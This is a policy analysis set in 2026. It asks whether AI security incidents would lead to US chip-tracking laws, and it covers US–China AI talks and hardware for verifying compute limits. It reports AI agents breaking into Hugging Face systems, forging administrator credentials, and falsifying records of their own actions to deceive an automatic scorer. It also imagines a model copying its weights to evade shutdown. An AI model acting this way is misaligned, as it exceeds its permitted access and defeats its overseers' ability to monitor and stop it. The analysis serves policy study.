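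On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Its kill switch would apply to AI systems, not chips. According to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, the bill would require large developers to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut a system down entirely. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency, and a company that defied the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

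Other members used the incidents to support plans they already had. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wanted more resources for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that works on AI testing. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, called for hearings and for passage of the FRONTIER Act, the AI oversight bill she wrote with Obernolte (FedScoop, *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*). In September, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Ten House members from both parties cited the escapes in asking their leaders to speed up the pending oversight bills (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

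Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI on 10 September. The White House secured a voluntary agreement from leading AI companies on 29 September, and Hawley held a hearing the next day. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes his argument for making developers liable: "if you break it, you pay for it."

Australia's reaction also centred on developers. The government set up a taskforce and was considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Ministers plan AI safety legislation for 2027.

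The chip bills were already well advanced before the incidents. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), they were in the Senate manager's amendment on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The incidents could still have helped the bills survive the autumn negotiations, but the bills' sponsors made little visible use of the incidents. The Korea Times reported that in November, Banks, Warren and Ricketts cited Nvidia or Megaspeed. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* likewise presents the bills' clearance in December as a sign of how far Washington had soured on Nvidia.

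Hawley had cosponsored the Chip Security Act in December 2025 and was now leading a Senate inquiry into AI agents, so he was unusually well placed to connect the two subjects. But at the hearing he proposed liability as the remedy. The Alliance for Secure AI, whose head later commented on the chip bills' chances, signed an open letter asking Congress to investigate the breach and consider stronger oversight of how companies develop and test AI.

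### Why chip rules were a poor fit

OpenAI and Anthropic are American developers testing their own models, and none of the three accounts involves a smuggled chip. The pending bills cover only exported chips. Even if Congress extended the Chip Security Act to chips inside the United States, a location check would presumably have shown that OpenAI's chips were in their expected location.

Workload verification would have done little better. It could have confirmed that the chips were running cybersecurity tests, which OpenAI already knew. OpenAI needed to monitor the models themselves to understand in time how its agents were behaving. The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines by 11 July, but OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July, so even if every chip had a remote off-switch, it would not have been used during those eight days.

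In Congress, the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees handle chip exports, while Hawley chairs a homeland security subcommittee and the AI Kill Switch Act would amend the Homeland Security Act. Lawmakers and staff who do not write export law therefore tend to handle incidents caused by a developer.

A domestic incident could lead indirectly to chip rules. At Hawley's hearing, senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would let China take the lead. Anyone who wants to slow American developers needs an answer to that objection, and limiting China's supply of chips is an obvious one.

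A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that it would also direct the government to use policies such as export controls to stop others from building such systems abroad. Sanders's office justified the bill by citing the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents and a similar one at Meta. This links the incidents to export policy, but it is not yet a proposal for tracking chips. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass.

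Officials can also apply export law to AI models directly. Lieu's press release for the Kill Switch Act cited the administration's earlier use of export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns. An administration alarmed by a particular model may find export controls quicker than changing the chips that run it.

### Warning shots and public opinion

In debates about AI, a warning shot is an incident alarming enough to change behaviour but small enough to recover from. OpenAI used the term for the Hugging Face attack. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

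The hopeful version of the argument has three steps: dangerous abilities will cause visible, limited failures before they cause a catastrophe, people will recognise these failures for what they are, and governments will then act before the catastrophe. July's events support the first step reasonably well, since OpenAI described the failure publicly and changed its practices.

It is less certain that a future incident would be recognized, because it might be harder to see. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the evaluated transcripts contained small successful falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people, but a more capable model using the same methods could leave investigators with a misleading account. An incident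 might also stay hidden simply because nobody reports it. OpenAI's Jason Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if the company had not reported it.

On the third step, surveys suggest that people who see AI as more dangerous are more likely to support regulating it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured how strongly people in seven countries agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. Those who saw AI as high-risk agreed more strongly, while political ideology made no clear difference. This doesn't show that an incident would increase support by raising perceived risk, because the study compares different people, and those who see AI as dangerous may differ from the rest in other ways.

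The study also implies that lack of public support is not the main obstacle to regulation, since even the less popular designs scored above the midpoint of the scale. An incident might make existing supporters care more without adding many new ones, and a survey question about agreement would largely miss that change.

Opinion can also move a long way without a disaster. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023:

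| Share who thought AI should be regulated | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All local officials | 56% | 74% | +18 |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 |

The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. The biggest AI event of that period was a popular product release, ChatGPT in November 2022, not an accident. The surveys cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, but they make it hard to argue that only a catastrophe can shift officials' views.

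An August poll by JWS Research could serve as a baseline for the 2026 incidents. It found that 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. The poll was taken after the Hugging Face attack but before Australians heard about the Medicare incident. Repeating the question would show whether opinion had changed, but not which event had changed it.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could show a random half of their sample an account of a real incident, then ask everyone about specific measures, including liability for developers and location checks on chips. If about 70 per cent of people initially supported a measure, detecting a 5-point rise by the usual statistical standards would take roughly 1,250 people in each half. Asking about chips separately matters because an incident might raise support for regulating AI developers without changing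 support for location checks.

Turning support into law is also difficult. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that a bipartisan bill on children's online safety has repeatedly stalled, and that Congress did little with a Senate working group's 2024 AI recommendations.

### Three Mile Island

The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island shows what it takes for an incident to produce technical requirements. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Pennsylvania plant and cooling water drained from the reactor. A light on the control panel had gone out, indicating only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators thought the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted, though little radiation escaped.

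The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required plants across the country to install instruments that showed the actual position of such valves and warned operators when the reactor was losing its margin of cooling. Plants also had to put a technical adviser on each shift and add a display that showed the most important safety readings together. The commission had set out most of these requirements by the end of 1980.

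Investigators had traced the accident to particular faults, and engineers knew how to fix them. The commission also licensed every commercial reactor, so it could impose the changes without waiting for Congress to create a new system of control.

In September 1977, the same kind of valve that later stuck open at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The reactor was running at low power and its operators recovered in time. The lesson did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island, and the industry made its big changes only after the meltdown there. This supports the view that near misses achieve little, although it is one case and the Hugging Face attack received far more publicity than Davis-Besse.

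Export licences have a weakness much like the control-room light's, because they record where a chip is supposed to go rather than where it is. Location verification would fill that gap. If a diverted chip were behind a disaster, regulators would have a clear fault to correct and a fix that Nvidia has already built. BIS could add the check to export licences, perhaps quickly, since its remote-access rule took effect four days after its release. The July attack exposed a need for different fixes, chiefly better isolation of test systems and monitoring of what agents do, but no American agency has power over AI developers comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power over reactors.

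### An attack using diverted chips

Suppose that AI agents disable hospital computers in several American cities, and investigators trace the agents to Nvidia chips in Shenzhen that an exporter had sold to a company in Malaysia. Such an attack might not need many chips. If one eight-chip server could run 50 agents at once, the 1,200 agents on the message board would have needed 24 servers, or 192 chips, slightly fewer than the 27 servers in a single order in the Earthmade case.

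Location verification could have warned the exporter not to fill further orders, but it would not disable the 192 chips already in China. A kill switch might disable them, if the smugglers had not blocked the signal.

It would be difficult to find out which chips were involved. A hospital under attack sees traffic from the internet, often relayed through other people's machines, and nothing in that traffic identifies the attacker's processor. OpenAI could link its agents to Hugging Face within days because it had its own logs, but a hostile operator would be unlikely to share such records. The evidence might come out months later and rest on classified intelligence, like the claim that DeepSeek trained on Blackwells in Inner Mongolia.

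If the link held up, this event would be the most likely of the three hypothetical cases to produce a stricter tracking law. Cotton, Huizenga and Foster already have a text, and could restore the 180-day deadline, make reporting of missing chips compulsory or require auditors to test working hardware. But if the attackers had rented the same 192 chips in Johor, the chips would have passed every location check and fallen far below the November rule's licensing threshold. Congress would then be more likely to look at the rental threshold and customer checks, which supporters of the AI Overwatch Act would probably take up.

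### A model outside its developer's control

In a second case, a model copies its own weights to rented servers and keeps running after its developer shuts down the original. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out in any of its three incidents. If a model did, the AI Kill Switch Act would help the developer little, because the developer would not control the servers.

Knowing the chips' location would not help much either, since the rented servers could be in an ordinary data centre in Virginia. Officials would first need to know which cloud company was running the model. Rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and stop a job on a lawful order could address much of the problem without any change to the chips. Lieu and Moran could add such rules to their bill.

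A chip requirement could go further by preventing hardware from running a large model without a valid signature from the model's developer. This would need secure processors like those proposed for verifying international agreements, and it would have to cover chips inside the United States. Foster is the most natural sponsor, given his earlier interest in a boot lock.

This case would strengthen both sides' arguments in the kill-switch dispute. Supporters could cite a system that nobody could turn off. Opponents could repeat Nvidia's warning that attackers would target a central off-switch, and add that the attacker might now be the model itself. In July, OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials for one of the company's internal systems, and a network that could disable millions of chips would need protection from agents at least that capable.

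### Mass harm from an openly released model

For the third case, suppose that a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, and thousands of people use the model for fraud and for attacks on small businesses, hospitals and schools. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities shown in July.

By then it would be too late for most chip rules to help. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 12 chips could hold the 1.6 terabytes of weights in DeepSeek's larger V4, and two ordinary servers could run it. Smaller models need much less hardware. No export system can track every pair of servers, and many users would run the model on lawfully bought chips.

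Chip rules could make a difference earlier, while the developer was training the model. For a Chinese model, the relevant rules are limits on chip sales, checks for smuggled chips and the remote-access rule. Moolenaar asked in January 2026 for limits on Chinese AI models in the United States, and after such an incident he would probably call for both those limits and tighter export controls. If the model came from an American company, the obvious remedies would be Hawley's liability proposal or the Sanders–Casar bill's requirement for federal approval before deployment.

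The Kill Switch Act might not apply to such a developer. HotHardware reports that the act covers systems trained with more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, $100 million buys 50 million GPU-hours, about 18 times what DeepSeek reported for V3. Coverage would also depend on how the developer released the weights, since nobody can switch off copies that others have downloaded.

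### Blame and haste

Some campaigners believe that a sufficiently bad incident would force Congress to act. The reaction to the July attack gives this view some support, because Republicans and Democrats both introduced or promoted bills within weeks even though the attack did limited harm. A disaster with deaths would presumably create much more pressure to act, but that pressure might not be for chip requirements.

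A disaster could just as easily lead to action against one company. After the Hugging Face attack, senators wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether developers could be held responsible under an existing anti-hacking law. These responses are aimed at punishing someone or making them pay, as were the sanctions on Toshiba in 1987. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) instead blamed the reliance on voluntary company safety practices and called for enforceable standards, but its argument was also about developers.

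The chip bills would gain more support if China were blamed for the incident, whether or not the chips had mattered. A disaster caused by a Chinese model would strengthen the case for selling China fewer chips, even if the developer had trained the model entirely on legally bought hardware. Chip tracking would then gain support even though it could not have prevented the disaster. If American and Chinese models were failing in similar ways, the incident might instead encourage calls for an internationally verified slowdown.

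Congress might also act too quickly and require the wrong thing. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI admitted its role and almost five weeks before the detailed reports came out. According to HotHardware, the bill covers companies that make their technology available to third parties, but the model mainly responsible for the attack was reserved for OpenAI's internal research. Depending on the exact definitions, the bill might not have covered that model. The bill's 15-day reporting deadline looks more useful. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, so a similar duty to inform Australia would have moved the notice from 10 September to 27 August or earlier.

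A hurried chip mandate could do more damage. For example, a rule might disable any chip that misses a daily check. If a million chips were in use and one in a thousand missed the check each day because of a network fault, the rule would shut off 1,000 lawful chips a day, some of which might be running hospital systems. A rule that required a phone call to the customer after a missed check would catch the same smugglers with far less risk.

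Having a decent law already written is the best protection against a bad one drafted in an emergency. Supporters of the Chip Security Act have an advantage because their text has been revised for more than a year. If the Act passes, an AI disaster while the Commerce Department is writing the detailed rule could affect how strict that rule is, even if the chips involved had never left the United States.

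## Whether US–China AI talks would bring chips built for verification

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want proof that the other was complying. Some of that proof could come from verification-ready hardware, meaning chips and data-centre equipment that let another country check how their owner has used them. The Chip Security Act would not produce such hardware, because it concerns whether exported chips have been diverted. The two governments resumed official talks on AI in 2026. They have promised to warn each other about serious incidents and expect to compare safety practices, neither of which requires new chips.

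### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The previous round of official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly, partly because of chips. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four participants recalled that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. The United States had sent technical experts and China had sent foreign-policy experts, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two countries still reached a narrow agreement that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

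The US and China returned to AI talks out of fear of one model, Anthropic's Mythos, which officials told the Los Angeles Times had alarmed both capitals. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two leading AI powers had let more than two years pass without such talks.

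China's commerce ministry announced that the first session took place in September, within the regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). In 2024, the National Security Council and the State Department had led the American side (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Moving AI into trade talks probably makes it harder to keep export controls out of them, since the controls are a trade grievance for China.

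Trump and Xi then met at the White House, and both governments published the results on 25 and 26 September. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a channel for communicating about incidents, and a next meeting by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). It also said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence".

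China's list of eight outcomes includes the same dialogue and channel but calls the subject artificial intelligence, according to 香港中通社's *中國外交部：尊重美方“超級智能”提法* (2026). Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about the difference, said only that China respected the American choice of term. The White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so its name for the dialogue does not imply that anyone is negotiating limits on machines more capable than people.

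Neither government has said which incidents would justify using the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggested it could be used if an AI agent broke into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done that summer. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. This would require new reporting rules and some technical staff, but no changes to the chips.

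The November meeting added little that hardware could check. Before leaving for Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. Even if a perfect record of a chip's calculations showed that a model had recommended a strike, it would not show whether an officer had thought about the recommendation before approving it.

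AI chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, but they caused tension outside it. The Commerce Department had issued its remote-access rule three days earlier, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports. China still promised more cooperation on AI despite the new controls, which the summit evidently did not stop. It is unclear whether officials held the promised November session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

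### The July letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for more than either government has offered. The first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories later passed 1,200.

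The signatories asked Washington to back work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They wrote that the world lacks those tools, in a passage that Fortune (2026) quotes, and that society may need "the option to buy time", in a passage that Reece (2026) reposted. They did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise reads the request as preparation for coordinating later.

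The letter's request doesn't specify a chip or a deadline. But a tool for slowing AI in two rival countries at once has to let each country check whether the other has slowed down, and computing power is the obvious thing to measure. The letter is therefore a good argument for funding verification research, but not for putting any particular feature into next year's chips.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out three steps in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Evaluators with access to a company's staff and systems can work on ordinary hardware. American companies coordinating their pace could rely on contracts, auditors and courts. The need for special hardware is strongest at the third step, because American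 courts cannot compel a foreign government to disclose its records.

### Checking a limit on training

Suppose the two countries agreed to require joint approval for any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so at 40 per cent utilisation it would perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. Exceeding the limit in that time would take roughly 29,000 H100s.

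Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, worked out much of the basic scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Later proposals differ in many details but keep the general approach.

Each country would first declare its chips, with serial numbers and addresses. Inspectors could check the list against sales records and chip factories' output. They could also look for undeclared sites. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 29,000 chips would draw 58 megawatts, which is hard to hide at a standalone site but easier to hide inside a larger data centre that does other work.

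Inspectors would then confirm that the listed chips exist and are where the list puts them, using signed replies, timed pings and visits.

The next step is to record what the chips compute. In Shavit's design, a chip's firmware would occasionally save a hash of the model weights held in the chip's memory. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and changing a single weight changes it, but nobody can work out the weights from the hash. A developer could therefore hand over hashes without revealing its model, and could not later claim that the chip had been training a different one.

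The last step tests whether the developer's account of the run is true. The developer would keep a transcript with the training data, code, settings and saved copies of the weights. An inspector would pick a stretch of the run at random, repeat it from a saved copy, and check whether the result matched the next hash. To protect secrets, the inspector would repeat it on a sealed cluster that both countries had examined, and only the answer "match" or "no match" would leave the cluster. Repeating 1 per cent of a run would use about 1 per cent of the run's computing power.

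Inspectors could read the logs of a random sample of chips rather than all of them. If a country had declared a million chips and secretly used 29,000 of them for a forbidden run, checking 100 at random would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used in the run, and the chance would be higher if the run used more chips.

The calculation doesn't work if chips are missing from the list. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 is equivalent to 290,000 H100s, ten times what the forbidden run would require. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include these chips, and their serial numbers would let American prosecutors identify the companies that sold them. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for past smuggling, which would be hard to get from a Congress that has spent two years trying to stop smuggling.

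The AI researcher David Krueger suggested to Canadian members of parliament that verification might instead work from a list of permitted types of AI system (openparliament.ca). A developer would have to show that its job was on the list, which could be simpler than proving that no part of a data centre was doing something forbidden. New kinds of work would have to wait until both countries added them to the list.

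### What engineers have built

Most of the individual steps exist in some form, but not in the form a treaty would need.

| Step | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the chips | Sales and export records, factory output figures | A reliable count of chips already sold, resold or smuggled |
| Confirm identity and place | Attestation on Nvidia's newer chips, ping tests on H100s | Keys and servers that both governments trust |
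| Record the computation | Software logs that the operator controls | Logs that the chip's owner cannot alter |
| Test the records | Exact repeats of small training runs | Repeats of frontier runs in a neutral facility |

Repeating a training run exactly is hard because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and the differences grow over thousands of steps until the hashes no longer match. In a 2024 paper, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh addressed this by having the trainer record how it rounded. They got identical results across different types of Nvidia GPU, but their largest model had 117 million parameters, and DeepSeek's larger V4 model has almost 14,000 times as many.

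The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple described in 2025. A second processor, housed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, would monitor the chip's activity. It could report that the chip had followed a rule, or block a job that broke one. The designers want anyone to be able to inspect the software, and they want the rules to be changeable after the chip is sold. In an agreement between two countries, changing the rules could require both governments' signatures, so that neither could secretly use the device against the other.

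FlexHEG is still a proposal, and someone would have to design the hardware, manufacture it and then let hostile experts attack it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) says that many verification technologies still had to be built or tested under pressure. Tampering is an especially serious problem in a US–China agreement because a government could have a national laboratory spend years trying to extract a key from a chip, while a smuggler might lack the skill to do it.

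### Checking purchases and checking each other

A United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI describes two ways governments can use computing hardware as a control point. They can control its movement or change its design. The Chip Security Act mainly takes the first approach. Mutual verification needs some of both and would apply to a very different set of chips.

Under the Act, American officials would check American chips in other countries. The June 2026 House text exempts every chip on US soil, and it could not apply to chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. Mutual verification would have to cover both groups of chips. China would hardly accept limits on its own training if OpenAI's clusters in Texas were not inspected, and the United States would gain little from inspecting Chinese-owned H200s if the prohibited training run could take place on Huawei chips instead.

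Huawei's share matters more as China buys less from Nvidia. Bessent said after Shenzhen that there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200 as China tried to build up its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought Chinese chipmakers were many years behind. But export law can only require a feature in chips that China wants to import, so every order that moves to Huawei is for a chip that Congress can't regulate and only a treaty could cover.

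Tracking would still help build some of the kinds of tools that inspectors under a treaty could use. Chipmakers would get practice managing keys for millions of chips, companies would build landmark servers, and Commerce could keep a register of where exported chips are. But House drafters have left the politically difficult parts, workload verification and compulsory hardware changes, out of the bill.

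The main argument against treating tracking as a first step is that it harms trust. China's internet regulator had already used American tracking proposals to accuse Nvidia of building backdoors into the H20. If Nvidia holds the keys and an American server receives the replies, a Chinese official has good reason to regard the system as surveillance, even if its purpose is modest. That official might then refuse a similar-looking device in a treaty, even one with open software and shared keys.

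It is unclear how much difference this makes, because Beijing was already suspicious of American limits on AI at the Geneva talks, a year before Cotton introduced his bill. An easy way for Congress to reduce the damage would be to require companies to publish the code that answers pings and let foreign experts test it. Applying the same check to chips inside the United States would do more, but the bill would lose much of its industry and Republican support.

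### How fast new chips would spread

Even a chip that both governments trusted would take years to matter. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips on the day a verification feature becomes standard, the stock doubles every year, and nobody retires an old chip. After one year there are 20 million chips, and the 10 million new ones have the feature, so it covers half the stock. After two years there are 40 million, of which 30 million have it, or three quarters. In general, after *t* years:

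share with the feature = 1 − 1/2ᵗ

The feature would spread more slowly if the stock of chips grew more slowly. If the stock grew by 50 per cent a year, a third of it would have the feature after one year and 56 per cent after two. Coverage would also be lower if some manufacturers did not adopt the feature. If they made a fifth of new chips and the stock doubled each year, the share after two years would be 60 per cent instead of 75.

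The absolute numbers are less encouraging than the percentages, because all 10 million old chips are still there after two years and 29,000 of them would be enough to break the limit in the earlier example. Wear would remove them slowly. In the study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the operator replaced about 0.45 per cent of its GPUs a year, and at that rate only 45,000 of the 10 million chips would be removed annually. A government determined to cheat might also accept the higher electricity costs of running old chips instead of new ones.

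Designing the chips would add to the delay. If engineers needed three years to produce a secure chip and began in January 2027, secure chips would become standard in January 2030 and make up half the stock a year later. Frontier training would probably move to the new chips sooner, because developers want the fastest hardware for their largest runs. Secure chips would therefore cover declared frontier projects fairly early but secret projects on old hardware very late.

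### Checks for the chips already in use

Some verification methods don't require waiting for chips built for verification. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, only one of which relies on security features built into the chips. Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. These five layers could cover old chips and Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's new ones.

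A device on the network cables, for example, could measure or limit the traffic between groups of servers. Chips training a model constantly exchange updates to it, while chips using a finished model to answer questions send much less data. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is 2 terabytes, which takes about 27 minutes over a link limited to 10 gigabits a second. At that speed, the 100,000 exchanges in a training run would take about five years, but the same link could carry a very large number of text replies.

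Developers have ways around this. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2023 that a training method called DiLoCo worked as well as the usual method in their tests while using 500 times less communication. In the example, it would cut the waiting from five years to under four days. Their models were small, so the method might not do as well at a trillion parameters, but inspectors could not safely assume that it would fail.

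People can reveal things that no device would detect, such as the existence of an undeclared data centre where they work. Inspectors could interview staff or offer them protection, much as the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report smuggling. Of the six layers, this one is the least equal between the two countries, because a whistleblower in Inner Mongolia could go to prison for revealing state secrets, while one in California can talk to a newspaper.

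The available retrofits suggest that talks could produce an agreement before a new chip. The agreement would probably rely at first on declarations, inspectors and devices on cables, and later on purpose-built chips that make the checks less intrusive.

### The nuclear test bans

A similar argument arose in arms control over whether the agreement or the technology should come first. In 1958 American and Soviet scientists meeting in Geneva proposed detecting nuclear tests with a network of more than 160 land stations and about ten ships. Within months the United States reported that its own underground tests showed small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had assumed.

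That dispute created the demand for better instruments. Washington started a large research programme, Vela Uniform, and by the late 1960s it had paid for standard seismographs at more than a hundred stations worldwide. But the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did not wait for these instruments before signing a treaty. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could already detect violations reasonably well, and left out underground tests. The two superpowers had failed to agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviets would accept no more than three.

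Improved seismology then gradually made stricter limits easier to defend. A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, but it entered into force only in 1990, after years of American doubts about measuring the size of Soviet explosions. In 1988 each country let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, which helped to resolve those doubts. The comprehensive test ban of 1996 has a worldwide monitoring network but is still not in force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

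In this history, talks came first and led to funding for the science. The early treaty covered only what existing methods could check, and better methods later expanded what a treaty could cover but did not make governments agree. Applied to AI, this suggests that an early deal would cover large declared data centres and leave out smaller or hidden ones. It also suggests that the current dialogue will not create much demand for hardware until the two sides discuss a limit that somebody could break, which an exchange of testing practices does not include.

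AI training would be harder to verify than nuclear tests in one respect, because verification would depend much more on access that the other country grants and can withdraw. Seismic waves cross borders, so American stations could detect Soviet tests without permission, and neither country had to redesign its bombs. A data centre running AI training gives off heat and uses electricity, but so does every other data centre. The 1988 experiment may be the best model to follow. Each country could let the other's engineers check one fairly small training run on a cluster it was willing to open to them, which would test the methods before either side had to rely on them.

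### The sceptics' case

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows. On the panel that VOA reported, he said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and a country that expects to catch up has little reason to accept limits. In May, Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks on AI governance with China. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

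Even people who favour the dialogue want it to avoid bargaining. Brookings calls for regular contact between technical experts, but not a negotiation in which each side gives something up. The Carnegie analysis rejects a "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States would relax its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The risk is that China could abandon the commitments at any time and keep the chips, and no reliable method of checking the commitments exists yet. The counterargument is that access to chips is what China has asked for since Geneva, so ruling it out leaves American negotiators with little to offer except limits on their own companies.

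Verification also has drawbacks that its supporters admit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes the full text of a model treaty, accepts that the plan would give up America's lead and that the checks might leak sensitive information. It argues for the treaty anyway because a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous, so people who doubt that danger have no reason to accept these drawbacks.

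A limit set in computing operations would also become less effective over time. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a run of 10²⁶ operations in three years' time would achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁶ today. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more data centres, including smaller ones, under inspection.

These objections are stronger against a treaty in the next two years than against research. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If his successor wanted a verified limit and engineers only then began a three-year design process, the feature would become standard in 2032 and reach half the stock in 2033. If they had begun in 2027, the chips would be a year from release when the new president took office.
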